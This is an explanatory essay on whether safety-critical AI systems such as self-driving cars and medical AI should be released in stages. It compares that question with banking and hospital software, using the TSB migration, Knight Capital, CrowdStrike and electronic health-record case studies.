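# When to release safety-critical AI feature by feature: the comparison with banking and health-care software

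## When to release safety-critical AI feature by feature: placeholder

The heading above is a slip and should be deleted; the section starts below.

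## What does it mean to release a safety-critical system feature by feature?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or cause similarly serious harm. Examples include anti-lock brakes, ventilators, radiotherapy machines and aircraft flight controls. Incremental release means putting a system into use in steps, by adding functions, users or operating conditions, or by reducing supervision. The alternative is a single cutover, in which the new system replaces the old one for everyone at once.

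Much everyday software is released feature by feature. A bank might add cheque deposits to its phone app one year and loan applications the next, and a hospital may introduce electronic prescribing before electronic notes. Some people argue that self-driving cars, medical AI and general-purpose AI models should be released the same way. Whether they are right depends on why this approach works in banks and hospitals, when it does, and whether those reasons still apply to a system that can directly injure people, such as a self-driving car.

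*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It defines a safe system as one whose risk is below the level society tolerates. A staged release mostly reduces how often harm occurs, because fewer people are exposed while faults are still being found. It makes individual injuries milder only if the limits on the release do so, as a low speed cap would.

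### Four things that can grow

Strictly, releasing a system "feature by feature" means adding functions over time, as when a car that can keep its lane is updated so that it can also change lanes. But a release can also reach more users, as when the same version goes from a thousand cars to a million. It can cover more operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds, weather, patients or tasks the system is approved for. And it can run with less human supervision, as when a program that marked suspicious spots on scans for a radiologist starts to issue some reports that no radiologist reads.

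Each kind of growth changes something different. Adding users exposes more people to the same software. Adding a function changes the software and may break something that used to work. Adding operating conditions puts unchanged software in situations it has not handled before. Withdrawing the supervisor may require no change to the code, but it removes the person who was catching the errors.

People often describe all this with a single scale. The best-known example, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, has six levels of driving automation, with the driver doing less at each higher level. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* applies the idea to medical imaging. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues against a single label for clinical robots and for separate descriptions of what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides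 and answers for it. Release plans seem to need the same separation, because a move up "one level" can hide several changes made at once.

### The working vocabulary

Each step of an incremental release is a stage, with a fixed limit on who or what it exposes. A gate is the decision between stages to go on, stay or go back, based on criteria set beforehand. A driving test is a gate because the pass mark is set in advance and learners don't pass just for having spent a long time learning. In *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries*, a keynote to a cancer-policy workshop, Daniel Chu (2026), who used to work at the driverless-car company Waymo, argued that medical AI should also pass each gate based on evidence rather than a schedule.

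In a canary release, a team first sends a small share of users or traffic to the new version and compares the results with those of the old version. A coffee chain might try a new ordering app on one customer in a hundred and watch for lost orders.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a system processes live cases, but its output is only recorded, not acted on. In a car, for example, the software perceives the road and plans a path, but its commands never reach the steering or brakes.

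Rollback means returning to the earlier version. It stops further harm but does not undo harm already done. For example, reinstalling last month's email program will not recall messages the new one sent to the wrong people. A fallback is the person or simpler system that takes over when the main system fails, such as the stairs people use when a lift breaks down.

### The argument from banks and hospitals

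Someone who defends the gradual release of driverless cars by pointing to online banking is relying on something like this:

1. Each step is small, so little can go wrong in any one of them.
2. Users get used to the system as it grows.
3. Developers learn things from real use that no test would have shown.
4. Developers can correct faults before the next step.
5. These facts explain why incremental release works in banks and hospitals, and they hold for cars, medical AI and general-purpose models too.

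So those systems should also reach the public in steps.

Each part of this approach has defenders, though they usually defend the parts separately. Dawn Bell, an executive at the drug company Novartis, compares the adoption of AI in health care to drivers switching from paper maps to clumsy early GPS units and then to better ones. Chu argues that some failures appear only once a system operates in the real world, and recommends moving from staged pilots to wider use, with logging, incident review and rollback along the way. The physician Jonathan Slotkin said in an interview on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that human drivers illegally pass school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year, whereas a robot's mistake "can be rapidly remedied with a software update".

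Slotkin points to a real advantage of software, which is that one update can correct a whole fleet, while correcting a human driver changes only that driver. A bad update can also damage a whole fleet, which is a good reason for canary releases, where a few cars get the update first. But an update fixes only the fault and can't undo harm the fault has already caused. If a car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, there is no harm to undo, but if it hits a child, the new software can only protect other children.

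The word "small" is also ambiguous. A step can be small in lines of code, in the number of people exposed, or in the worst thing that can happen. Defenders of the argument need to show that the worst outcome is limited, or at least that exposure is tightly limited, and a short list of code changes establishes neither.

### Getting used to it

Fred Wilson, a venture capitalist, gave an early, plain statement of the feature-by-feature view in *Incremental Innovation*, an October 2014 post on the blog AVC. He had just taken delivery of a Tesla, and the company had just announced a software upgrade with Autopilot features. He had seen Google's driverless cars on a Californian highway and did not want to sit in the back seat of the first one. He thought that if the technology came feature by feature, starting with things like highway lane changes and parallel parking, people could "get used to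 it bit by bit" and eventually ride in the back seat without hesitation.

This is a claim about public acceptance. Wilson wanted to know how to change people's behavior, and the reasoning is sensible for that purpose. The post contains no claim that a car that gains features gradually will injure fewer people than one released complete. It also doesn't mention banks or hospitals, so anyone citing it for a comparison with them would have to make that comparison themselves.

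Public acceptance of a system doesn't always match its safety. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, published in Noema, treats a machine's performance and people's perception of it as different problems, and warns that improving one need not improve the other. A safe car may therefore remain unpopular. Safety engineers worry more about people accepting an unsafe car, and the comments under Wilson's post include an example. One reader, who owned a self-parking car, described pulling up to parking spaces in rental cars and waiting for them to park themselves. Another reader found it strange to fear riding in a driverless car but not to worry about the other people on the highway, and received the reply "never thought about it that way".

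Chu describes the same habit among people paid to supervise. When an AI system makes frequent errors, its supervisors override it constantly or give up on it. When errors are occasional and easy to see, they stay alert. When errors become very rare, their attention fades, and they are no longer a reliable fallback when the system does fail. Chu offers this as a lesson from experience, without data, but if it is even roughly right, then getting used to a system, whatever its benefits, can also make it more dangerous during any stage that relies on a human supervisor.

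After riding in a self-driving van at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, with a driver still in the front seat, Wilson wrote on AVC (2019) that it made sense to start where traffic was light and the map fairly simple. This approach gradually expands the conditions in which the system operates, and the reason for it is closer to safety than Wilson's earlier reason for going slowly. Carmakers have since disagreed about whether to add features or expand where the cars can drive.

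### From cars to medicine

*What AI in Health Care Can Learn from the Long Road to Autonomous Vehicles*, by Justin Norden and Nirav Shah in *NEJM Catalyst*, applies lessons from self-driving cars to medicine. According to This Week Health's summary, self-driving cars had progressed gradually and had not reached complete autonomy, so the paper recommends introducing AI into medicine in steps, starting with support for physicians' decisions.

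However, they did not expect medicine to reach full autonomy. They argued that AI might fully replace the human in vehicles, but that health care should prefer AI that assists clinicians over AI that replaces them. Their article is therefore weak support for the view that enough small steps will carry a system safely to full autonomy. Their account of cars is also out of date. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to Chu, who recalled that the industry had once thought incremental driver assistance was the only realistic path. Chu drew lessons for cancer care from Waymo, which had taken a different path, so the example of cars now supports at least two release plans.

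### Continuous delivery and approval before use

Software companies came to release often because it made their work easier and pleased their customers. Vöst and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry*, trace the practice to "continuous integration", a term the software engineer Grady Booch used in 1991. Each time a programmer submits a change, automatic tools rebuild and test the whole program, so errors show up quickly and a working version is always available. Sending that version to customers takes only a few more steps, and companies such as Facebook and Amazon came to do it routinely. They could offer a new function to a limited group and get reactions at once. Engineers call the wider practice DevOps because it joins development and operation in a loop.

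Silicon Valley's motto for releasing software feature by feature was "fail fast". Vöst and Wagner argue that when the customers are drivers instead of phone users, a carmaker that wants to fail fast must do so before delivery.

Safety engineers have traditionally followed the V-model, which the National Academies committee describes as the historical standard. They write down the requirements for the whole system, design it, and then test it against those requirements before customers accept it. They look for hazards first because an error found late costs far more to fix. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation shows what this kind of rigorous engineering can achieve. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

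Approving a finished system makes sense because safety is a property of the whole system. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on rapid release in automated driving and groups the difficulties into 11 clusters, several of which make small releases hard. Engineers must analyse the entire system at each feature release, including the hardware, even if only the software has changed. Updating the safety case for one bug fix can take up to two weeks, and a new feature or wider operating conditions take longer. Independent assessors usually get involved near the end, and some changes require them to certify the system again.

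Testing also takes time. Vöst and Wagner estimate that a whole vehicle needs tens of thousands of integration tests, each lasting several minutes because it runs on real hardware in real time. Thirty thousand three-minute tests would keep a single test bench busy for two months. Manufacturers therefore run benches in parallel and look for ways to select only the tests that a change affects.

Despite this, carmakers have released software the way software companies do. Vöst and Wagner studied updates that Tesla owners had logged for one generation of the car's software. Of 26 versions that reached more than 50 of the logged cars, 15 had appeared on a few cars more than a day before general release, sometimes up to four weeks before. They interpreted this as a form of canary release. But the logs record only timing, so they can't be used to determine whether Tesla compared results or had any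 criteria for continuing a release.

Approval before use also has a weakness when a system learns from data. Roads and hospitals are what the National Academies committee calls open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease appear even within the approved operating conditions. Engineers can test whether a system detects new things, but only with examples they have thought of, and they cannot check before deployment whether those examples resemble what the system will encounter. Some learning from use is therefore unavoidable, and the defenders of incremental release are right on this point.

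The same committee still wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to work out what went wrong after accidents. The two positions are consistent if this requirement applies only to broad use, so that a narrow stage may come before the full proof. But the committee also wants prior review of the kind medical researchers face when they experiment on people. On that view, an early stage is an experiment on the public and needs its own justification before it starts.

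Nouri and colleagues collect proposals for combining the two traditions, such as building safety cases in modules or starting with strict limits that engineers relax as they gather data. They found no paper that disputed any of these proposals. Because the field is so difficult, this probably means that few people have tested them rigorously.

### Where the comparison could fail

Whether the argument from banks and hospitals applies to a given system depends first on how bad one failure is. Releasing in stages limits how many failures occur, which helps most when each one is bearable. Whether anyone can undo the failure matters almost as much. A bank can often return money it debited by mistake, but rolling back a feature can't undo an injury it has already caused.

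Releasing in stages also depends on noticing harm quickly, because at each gate the developers can act only on harm they know about. A collision is obvious within seconds, but a tumour that a program missed may stay hidden for years. By then the developers could have passed several more gates with no sign of the problem in their figures.

Finally, early stages have to resemble later ones. Waymo chose Phoenix for its steady weather, grid of roads and relatively few pedestrians. This made the early stage safer but less informative about San Francisco's fog and hills. Chu says that each new city brought its own rare hazards. Even when two stages are alike, a short run without a mishap supports only a limited claim about a longer one.

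## Why can online banking usually be released in steps, and when has that failed?

Online banking does well on most of these criteria. When new payment code goes wrong, the damage is usually limited, someone notices within a day or so, and the bank can compensate for it with money. This is mostly because banks and lawmakers have set up protections for payments, not because of the software itself. The protections would work just as well if clerks made the mistakes.

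### What makes banking forgiving

Banks cap what a customer can send in a day, and they can set a lower cap for a new feature. If a bank offers 10,000 customers a new way to pay and limits each of them to £500 a day, it can misdirect at most £5 million a day, provided the cap works. The bank knows this maximum before the release, but few makers of safety-critical systems can as easily calculate the most harm a release could do in a day.

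Banks also regularly compare their ledgers with the records of other banks and the payment networks, which accountants call reconciliation. A payment should appear once as money leaving an account and once as money arriving in another. If new code loses a payment or sends it twice, the records won't match, and the bank can find the fault even if no customer complains.

A bank that finds a mistaken payment can often reverse it. For instance, a shop's bank can return a card payment, and a British customer is entitled to an immediate refund from their own bank if a direct debit goes wrong.

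The law then limits what customers can lose. In the United States, under Regulation E, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50 to unauthorised electronic transfers. After that the limit is $500, but a customer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can lose whatever a thief takes from then on. In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may lose up to £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card, and more if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

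Lawmakers wrote those limits to deal with theft, so the rules on the bank's own errors matter more for a faulty release. Under Regulation E, a bank must investigate an incorrect transfer, normally within ten business days. If it needs longer, it must generally credit the account in the meantime. The British regulations require a bank that carries out a payment wrongly to restore the account to the state it would have been in without the mistake.

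A refund rule gives customers little protection if the bank has collapsed, which is one reason supervisors make banks hold capital against operational failures as well as bad loans. If the bank is solvent, a payment error mostly becomes its loss instead of the customer's. Whether that makes it fair to try new code on customers without asking them is a separate, moral question.

Instant payments, such as those on Britain's Faster Payments system or FedNow in the United States, are an exception. They reach the recipient within seconds, and the sender's bank cannot simply recall them. It can ask for the money back, but the recipient may have spent it. The bank may still have to repay its own customer, and it then loses whatever it cannot recover. Customers who are tricked into sending money themselves have weaker protection. British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up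 to a cap, since October 2024, but the US Regulation E generally does not cover payments that customers made themselves.

The more serious exception is a failure that leaves customers without access to their money in the meantime. After the British bank TSB changed its computer systems in 2018, a member of a parliamentary committee read out a message from a customer whose balance had shown as zero for a week. According to UK Parliament's record of the hearing, the customer could not withdraw cash or pay by debit card, and had spent 14 hours on telephone banking. Paul Pester, then TSB's chief executive, replied that he did not recognise the situation. This kind of banking failure starts to resemble that of a safety-critical system, because a later refund can replace the money but can't undo the harm of going without food or medicine.

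### How a canary release catches a common fault

Suppose a bank handles 2 million payments a day and sends a random 1% of them, or 20,000, through new code. If a fault in the code makes 1 payment in 2,000 fail, about 10 of these will fail on the first day. The chance that none fails is about 1 in 22,000, so the bank will almost certainly have evidence of the fault by the evening. If it had released the code to everyone, about 1,000 payments would have failed that day.

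The bank still has to recognise that the new code is causing failures. Ten failures stand out if payments hardly ever fail under the old code. But if 1 payment in 200 already fails for ordinary reasons, such as a mistyped account number, the canary would produce about 100 failures on a normal day and 110 with the fault. Daily counts of that size often vary by 10 or so by chance, so the bank could not tell from one day's figures whether the new code had a fault.

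Waiting helps because the extra failures accumulate faster than the random variation does. After nine days the bank would expect about 900 ordinary failures, give or take 30, but it would see about 990 failures in total, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. By then the fault would have affected about 90 payments, still far fewer than in one day of full release. A bank that sorted its failures by type would probably find the fault sooner, since mistyped account numbers and crashed code produce different error messages.

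Both calculations assume that the fault is as common among payments in the canary as among other payments. That assumption fails if the fault affects only business accounts and the canary contains only personal ones, or if the fault appears only on the last day of the month, when employers pay wages. It also fails for capacity problems, because code that handles 20,000 payments a day may collapse under 2 million. A fault that hits one payment in a hundred million would probably not appear in the same canary for years.

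A canary release works well in banking when faults are fairly common, don't depend on scale, and cost little each time. Many faults in payment software probably fit that description.

### Do small releases fail less often?

The best evidence comes from *Implementing Technology Change*, a February 2021 review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. The review analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019, and also drew on questionnaires and workshops. It found that failed changes accounted for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and markets.

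HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that only 1.6% of technology changes caused an incident. That still came to more than 13,000 incidents, and 14% of them affected customers. Changes that firms classed as "major" were twice as likely to cause an incident as standard ones. People at the FCA's workshops attributed this to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces.

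Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than firms with longer release cycles, as the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow reports. This correlation favours incremental release, but the firms also differed in other ways. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) point out in *Implementing Technology Change*, their commentary on the review, that the firms releasing more often also made more use of cloud computing and relied less on old technology. Over 90% of the firms still depended on old systems to some extent. Modern systems may be easier to change, which would explain both why some firms release often and why their changes succeed.

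Splitting a major change into smaller ones can raise the success rate per change and still cause more incidents. Suppose a firm splits one major change into ten standard ones, each half as likely to cause an incident. It should now expect five times as many incidents. The pieces might be safer than an average standard change, which would reduce that number. Otherwise the firm gains only if the small incidents are much milder, or much quicker to fix, than the single large one. In banking that seems likely, since a small change that goes wrong has fewer possible causes to check and is easier to withdraw. Splitting the change would be a bad choice in a system where any incident, however small the change behind it, could kill someone.

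Many firms in the review also had a board that approved changes before release. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and according to Moyle and colleagues some went a full year without rejecting any. The FCA questioned how effective some of the boards were, and doubted that they approved so much because staff brought them only well-prepared changes. Adding approval steps to a release plan is of little use if reviewers never reject anything.

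### TSB: stages for the functions, one weekend for the customers

TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still rented Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new British version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS would build and run. TSB had about 5.2 million customers, and no major British bank had attempted a move of this size and complexity.

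TSB transferred some services early, from 2017 onward, including the mobile app, cash machines and Faster Payments, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) of the Prudential Regulation Authority. The notice explains why the authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined TSB. The bank also piloted the new platform with its own staff. Then, over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, it moved most of its remaining operations and its customer data in one main event.

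TSB (2019) said that every customer account had transferred "to the penny", but many customers couldn't reach their accounts. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), customers who couldn't use the app or website phoned instead and overloaded the phone lines, and those who couldn't get through went to branches, where the systems were also running slowly. Each channel was supposed to be a fallback for the others. Moving everyone together weakened these fallbacks, because a branch can cope when a few of its customers lose their app but not when thousands do on the same morning.

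The news report *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown* says that up to 1.9 million customers were unable to bank online, some for several weeks, and that the total cost to the bank was £330 million. Fraudsters exploited the confusion, and attacks peaked at 70 times their usual level, according to ITPro's *TSB's IT disaster pinned on 'big bang' approach to migration*. TSB did not return to normal service until 10 December. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined TSB a total of £48.65 million.

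Banking's usual protections partly worked here. The ledgers were right, the bank was solvent, and it compensated people. But customers couldn't get at their money, and correct ledgers didn't make up for that.

#### Was it phased?

In January 2019 TSB told Parliament that it had "completed a phased migration". The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board had commissioned to investigate, called it a "largely single event migration" and found that TSB had given too little thought to whether this was the right choice, as Tech Monitor reported. Each description is accurate in one respect, because TSB phased the move by function, with payments and the app going before other services, but did not phase the main move by customer. The Prudential Regulation Authority called it a predominantly single event data migration, "phased by functionality".

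The number of customers exposed mattered more for safety. Moving cash machines early limits what can go wrong with them, but not how many people lose access to their online accounts when those move later. Someone who hears that a release is "phased" should therefore ask what was divided up, and whether the most harmful failure could still affect everyone at once.

TSB had reasons for moving its customers together. It believed that Lloyds was resistant to a staged move, and staging would have cost more. Dividing the bank by product or by branch code would have left some customers with accounts on two platforms, unable to see all their money in one place. The supervisor also saw a danger in adding more phases late. In March 2018 it warned TSB that migrating in April or May with less of the work in place could create more opportunities for outages. ITPro's account of the Slaughter and May review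 attributes much of the failure to the single move, but doesn't show that moving customer by customer was practical. The stronger criticism is that TSB never properly compared the options.

TSB also could not return to Lloyds's platform if the new one failed, because the old platform would be disabled soon after the data was moved off it. A single cutover without rollback can be justified only by very good evidence that the new system works, because the first real test exposes every customer to any faults.

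#### What the early stages showed

TSB's board later said that its decision to go ahead took account of the "successful performance" of the services it had already moved, but the regulators described problems with those services. In October 2017 a report by TSB's own executives found that some incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery was too slow. Problems with Faster Payments, mobile banking and cash machines continued into early 2018, though with some improvement. TSB was reassured because it expected the platform to have matured by the main move, and it did not reassess whether SABIS could deliver.

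The failure lay in the decision to go ahead with the last stage. The early stages had produced useful warnings, but TSB treated them as teething problems. Its internal auditors then used the services already running to judge whether SABIS was ready for the main migration, without making clear that those services were simpler and depended on fewer suppliers. The early stages were too different from the last one to show that SABIS was ready, but they had gone badly enough to give TSB reason to doubt it.

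The staff pilot had a similar weakness. It involved more than 1,600 employees, or about 0.03% of the customer base. A pilot of that size can catch a screen that doesn't load, but it is a poor test of what happens when millions of people log in.

Testing should have covered that gap. The new platform had two data centres meant to run at the same time, so that either could keep the bank going if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use, but in the weeks before the move it agreed to test only one. Staff treated this as a technical matter and did not take it to the committee responsible. After the move, customers' online sessions failed because the two centres were set up differently. The FCA concluded that the abandoned test would probably have found the problem.

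The schedule made such shortcuts more likely. TSB had worked backward from a target of late 2017, missed it, and announced a new target of early 2018 before finishing the new plan. Its principles for reducing risk included a separate phase for repeating earlier tests once the software was stable, but it dropped that phase when time ran short. Load testing finished the day before the board met to approve the move.

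### Knight Capital: one server in eight

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker, not a bank, but its failure in 2012 shows a weakness in staging itself. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued after investigating.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new trading programme for small investors on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight wrote new code for the system that sent its customers' orders to the market. It installed the code on a few servers at a time over successive days from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

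The eighth server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the large order. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares already bought or sold, and never retested Power Peg. The old code could therefore keep sending orders after the large order had been filled. For the new release, Knight reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. That setting started the new function on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

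When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and began sending out smaller ones without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 for each customer order, and lost over $460 million.

Installing the code in stages did little to protect Knight. The exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the days spent on installation could not have shown how the servers would handle its orders. Every server received those orders for the first time on the same morning. A canary release would have put a handful of orders through each server first.

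Releasing in steps also created the hazard. During such a release, some machines run the new version and others the old one, and the two may handle the same instruction differently. Knight's servers ran mixed versions for longer than intended because one server never got the update. Testing each version alone won't find a fault that arises only when both run together. A team that releases in steps has to test the combinations of versions it will create and confirm that each step finished.

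Rolling back the release made matters worse. Knight's staff did not know the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which then started running Power Peg as well. A rollback is safe only if the old version can still handle what the rest of the system now sends it, and Knight had changed the meaning of a setting that the old version relied on.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

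Knight also could not rely on the usual protections of consumer banking. Its trades were real purchases and sales with other people, at prices its own orders had moved, and some of those people got worse prices as a result. Knight absorbed the main loss, which left it short of the capital it needed, and it combined with another firm the following year. Relying on a solvent party to pay for errors is a weaker safeguard when the losses from a single morning can threaten that party's solvency.

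### CrowdStrike: an update for everyone at once

The third case came from a supplier, CrowdStrike, which makes Falcon, a security program that many organisations run on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* lists hospitals, airlines, banks and government systems among those affected.

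CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But Falcon also received frequent updates that specified which suspicious behavior to detect. CrowdStrike classed these as configuration data, not code, and sent them out without the same stages. A bank could therefore delay new versions of the program and still receive the new data at the same time as everyone else.

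A new type of detection rule, which CrowdStrike had introduced in February, had 21 fields, but the program supplied information for only 20. CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April. They all worked because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing value, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed Windows.

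CrowdStrike acknowledged that it trusted this release partly because earlier ones had succeeded. But none of the earlier releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about whether it would work. A developer can learn little about a new release from the number of past successes unless those releases used the same parts of the system.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not restart the machines that had already crashed. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows computers running its Falcon software were back online ten days later.

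A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, because triggering it took neither heavy traffic nor an unusual customer. Affected machines crashed the next time Windows passed Falcon a certain routine kind of message. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the same machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and an even smaller first group of its own computers might have been enough to reveal the fault. Attackers also use the hours that a security company spends waiting, which is a good reason not to stretch a release over a month, but a much weaker reason to skip a first stage lasting an hour.

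CrowdStrike has since adopted most of the practices its detection updates lacked. It now releases new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step to watch for problems, and it can roll a rule back. Customers have more control over when and where they receive updates. CrowdStrike also fixed the mismatch, made the program check that a value exists before reading it, and began testing every field with a specific value. This testing matters as much as the staged release, because a canary group would also have missed the fault if its rules had accepted anything in the 21st field.

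The incident shows that a bank can release new payment code 1% at a time and still have its computers disabled by a supplier that updates all its customers at once. British firms already had evidence of this risk in 2019, when third parties caused 18% of the incidents they reported to the FCA, and 22% of those came from changes to the third party's technology. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track such changes effectively.

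### Trying out AI in banks

Financial supervisors have started to use staged testing for AI as well. Since 2016, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run a "sandbox" in which firms try new products on a limited number of real customers with safeguards in place. In 2025 it added AI Live Testing, in which it supports firms that are ready to put an AI system into use while they try it in real markets. A second group of firms was due to start in April 2026. The FCA has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing a separate set, so a bank remains responsible for what its system does to customers during a test.

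How much such a test can show depends on what the AI does. If it sorts payments, the canary calculation still applies, since a misdirected payment soon shows up in the ledgers. Mistakes in lending are harder to detect. Suppose a bank lets a new model decide 1% of its loan applications. A borrower the model should have refused may take a year or more to default, and if the model wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank never learns that this person would have repaid. Silent running would show where the new model disagrees with the old one, but not which of them is right. The bank could reach its next gate with no failed transactions but almost no evidence about the model's mistakes.

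## What happened when hospitals changed their record systems in steps?

A bank that loses a payment usually finds out when its ledgers don't match. Hospitals have no equally reliable check that patients received the care their doctors ordered, which adds to the risk of changing record systems.

An electronic health record holds a patient's history, medicines, allergies, notes and test results, and it also carries doctors' instructions to other staff. When a doctor orders an X-ray, the software sends the order to the radiology department, whose staff book the appointment and later return the images with a report. The software sends prescriptions to the pharmacy in much the same way, and it may warn the doctor that a new drug clashes with one the patient already takes. If an order is lost, the doctor assumes that someone is dealing with it, while the radiology staff have no reason to expect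 the patient. Because such failures can injure patients, a record system is safety-critical.

### Adding functions or replacing everything

Hospitals that moved from paper to computers could switch one feature at a time. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of maturity. A hospital starts with laboratory, pharmacy and radiology systems and a shared store of clinical data. It then adds nursing notes and an electronic record of the drugs nurses have given. Electronic ordering and advice on decisions come last. This sequence is cautious because staff read results on a screen before they send orders through one, and they can still use paper for whatever the computer does not yet do.

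Replacing one electronic system with another is harder to do in steps, because the functions already depend on each other. If a hospital moves prescribing to a new system but leaves allergy records in the old one, the new system can warn about a penicillin allergy only if the two exchange data correctly. Someone has to build that link, even though it will be used for only a few months. Staff have to remember which system holds which information, and orders can get lost between the two. A hospital can avoid most of these problems by replacing everything at once. An organisation with many hospitals can then switch one hospital at a time, although patients who visit both a hospital that has switched and one that hasn't still depend on both systems.

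The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has about 170 medical centres, ran into this problem when a few of them used a new record system and the rest used the old one. Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers grill VA, Oracle leaders over pharmacy-related patient safety issues* reports that a coding error made the new-system sites send out incorrect identifier numbers. At a U.S. congressional hearing, a lawmaker warned that veterans who went from a new-system hospital to an old-system one might have incorrect medication information there. *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA's health records system* (Shane, 2024) reports that federal watchdogs put the number of patients whose medication records might contain mistakes at nearly 250,000. VA had paused its rollout by then, which kept the new system out of more hospitals but also prolonged the period in which the two systems had to exchange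 data.

### Intermountain: ten regions, ten cutovers

Intermountain Healthcare, a non-profit with 23 hospitals and more than 185 clinics in Utah and southern Idaho, replaced its home-made systems with a commercial one from Cerner. It phased the rollout across ten regions, one after another, but replaced all the old systems in each region in a single cutover (Colicchio, Borbolla and colleagues, 2019, *Looking Behind the Curtain*).

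The researchers followed the first five regions from February 2013 to July 2017. Each month they collected 41 outcomes, of which 11 measured quality of care, 20 productivity and 10 safety. They used an interrupted time series, measuring each outcome many times before and after the switch and looking for a jump or a change of trend at that point. Sites that had not yet switched served as controls, so if a bad flu season had lengthened waits everywhere, waits would have risen at those sites too. An organisation that switches every site on the same day has no unswitched sites to compare with.

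*Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reports that emergency patients waited longer and stayed longer straight after the switch, and that both measures returned to their earlier levels within a year. New patient visits and laboratory orders fell and had not recovered when the study ended. The share of diabetic patients with controlled blood pressure dropped in all four regions with data and recovered in only two, after 7 to 16 months. The ten safety measures showed no consistent pattern across regions.

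Some of these changes may have come from how the new system recorded data rather than from changes in patients' health. Colicchio and colleagues interviewed 14 staff in the fourth region, who said that the new system gave them no way to mark a high blood pressure reading as temporary, so a patient whose blood pressure was under control could be counted as uncontrolled. Staff attributed a rise in recorded infections after hysterectomies to the new system's better detection. Other changes reflected real faults. For example, Intermountain had moved only part of its old data, which made the alerts for overdue laboratory tests less accurate.

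It is difficult to set criteria for a gate because a new record system changes how a hospital measures harm while also changing the care. If managers decide beforehand to stop when recorded infections rise, they might stop a system that only detects more of them, and they might approve one that detects fewer.

Intermountain postponed the switch in its fourth region because of problems in earlier regions, and the emergency department there hired 12 nurses beforehand. Emergency waits still rose and took six months to recover. The delay had pushed the switch into a slightly busier season, which may have contributed. But staff also needed months of practice with the new system, even though earlier regions could give them a list of faults and fixes.

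Studies elsewhere also found trouble soon after a switch. Miake-Lye and colleagues report that staff at one large academic health system filed five times as many reports about the safety of children's medicines after the switch, and the number took three months to return to normal. At Weill Cornell, a medical college in New York, however, prescribing errors fell over the two years after the change. None of this research shows whether phasing is safer than a single cutover, because the researchers compared hospitals before and after a switch, or with hospitals that had not switched. The main argument for phasing by site is still that it exposes fewer patients at first.

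### Deaths after a new system

Bogale and colleagues reviewed 54 studies published between 1998 and 2022 on electronic records and mortality. They report in their main text that 23 studies found a significant reduction in deaths, 29 found no significant effect and two found an increase, but their abstract gives 20, 32 and two. When they pooled the 42 studies with suitable data, the odds of death were about 6% lower with electronic records (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%).

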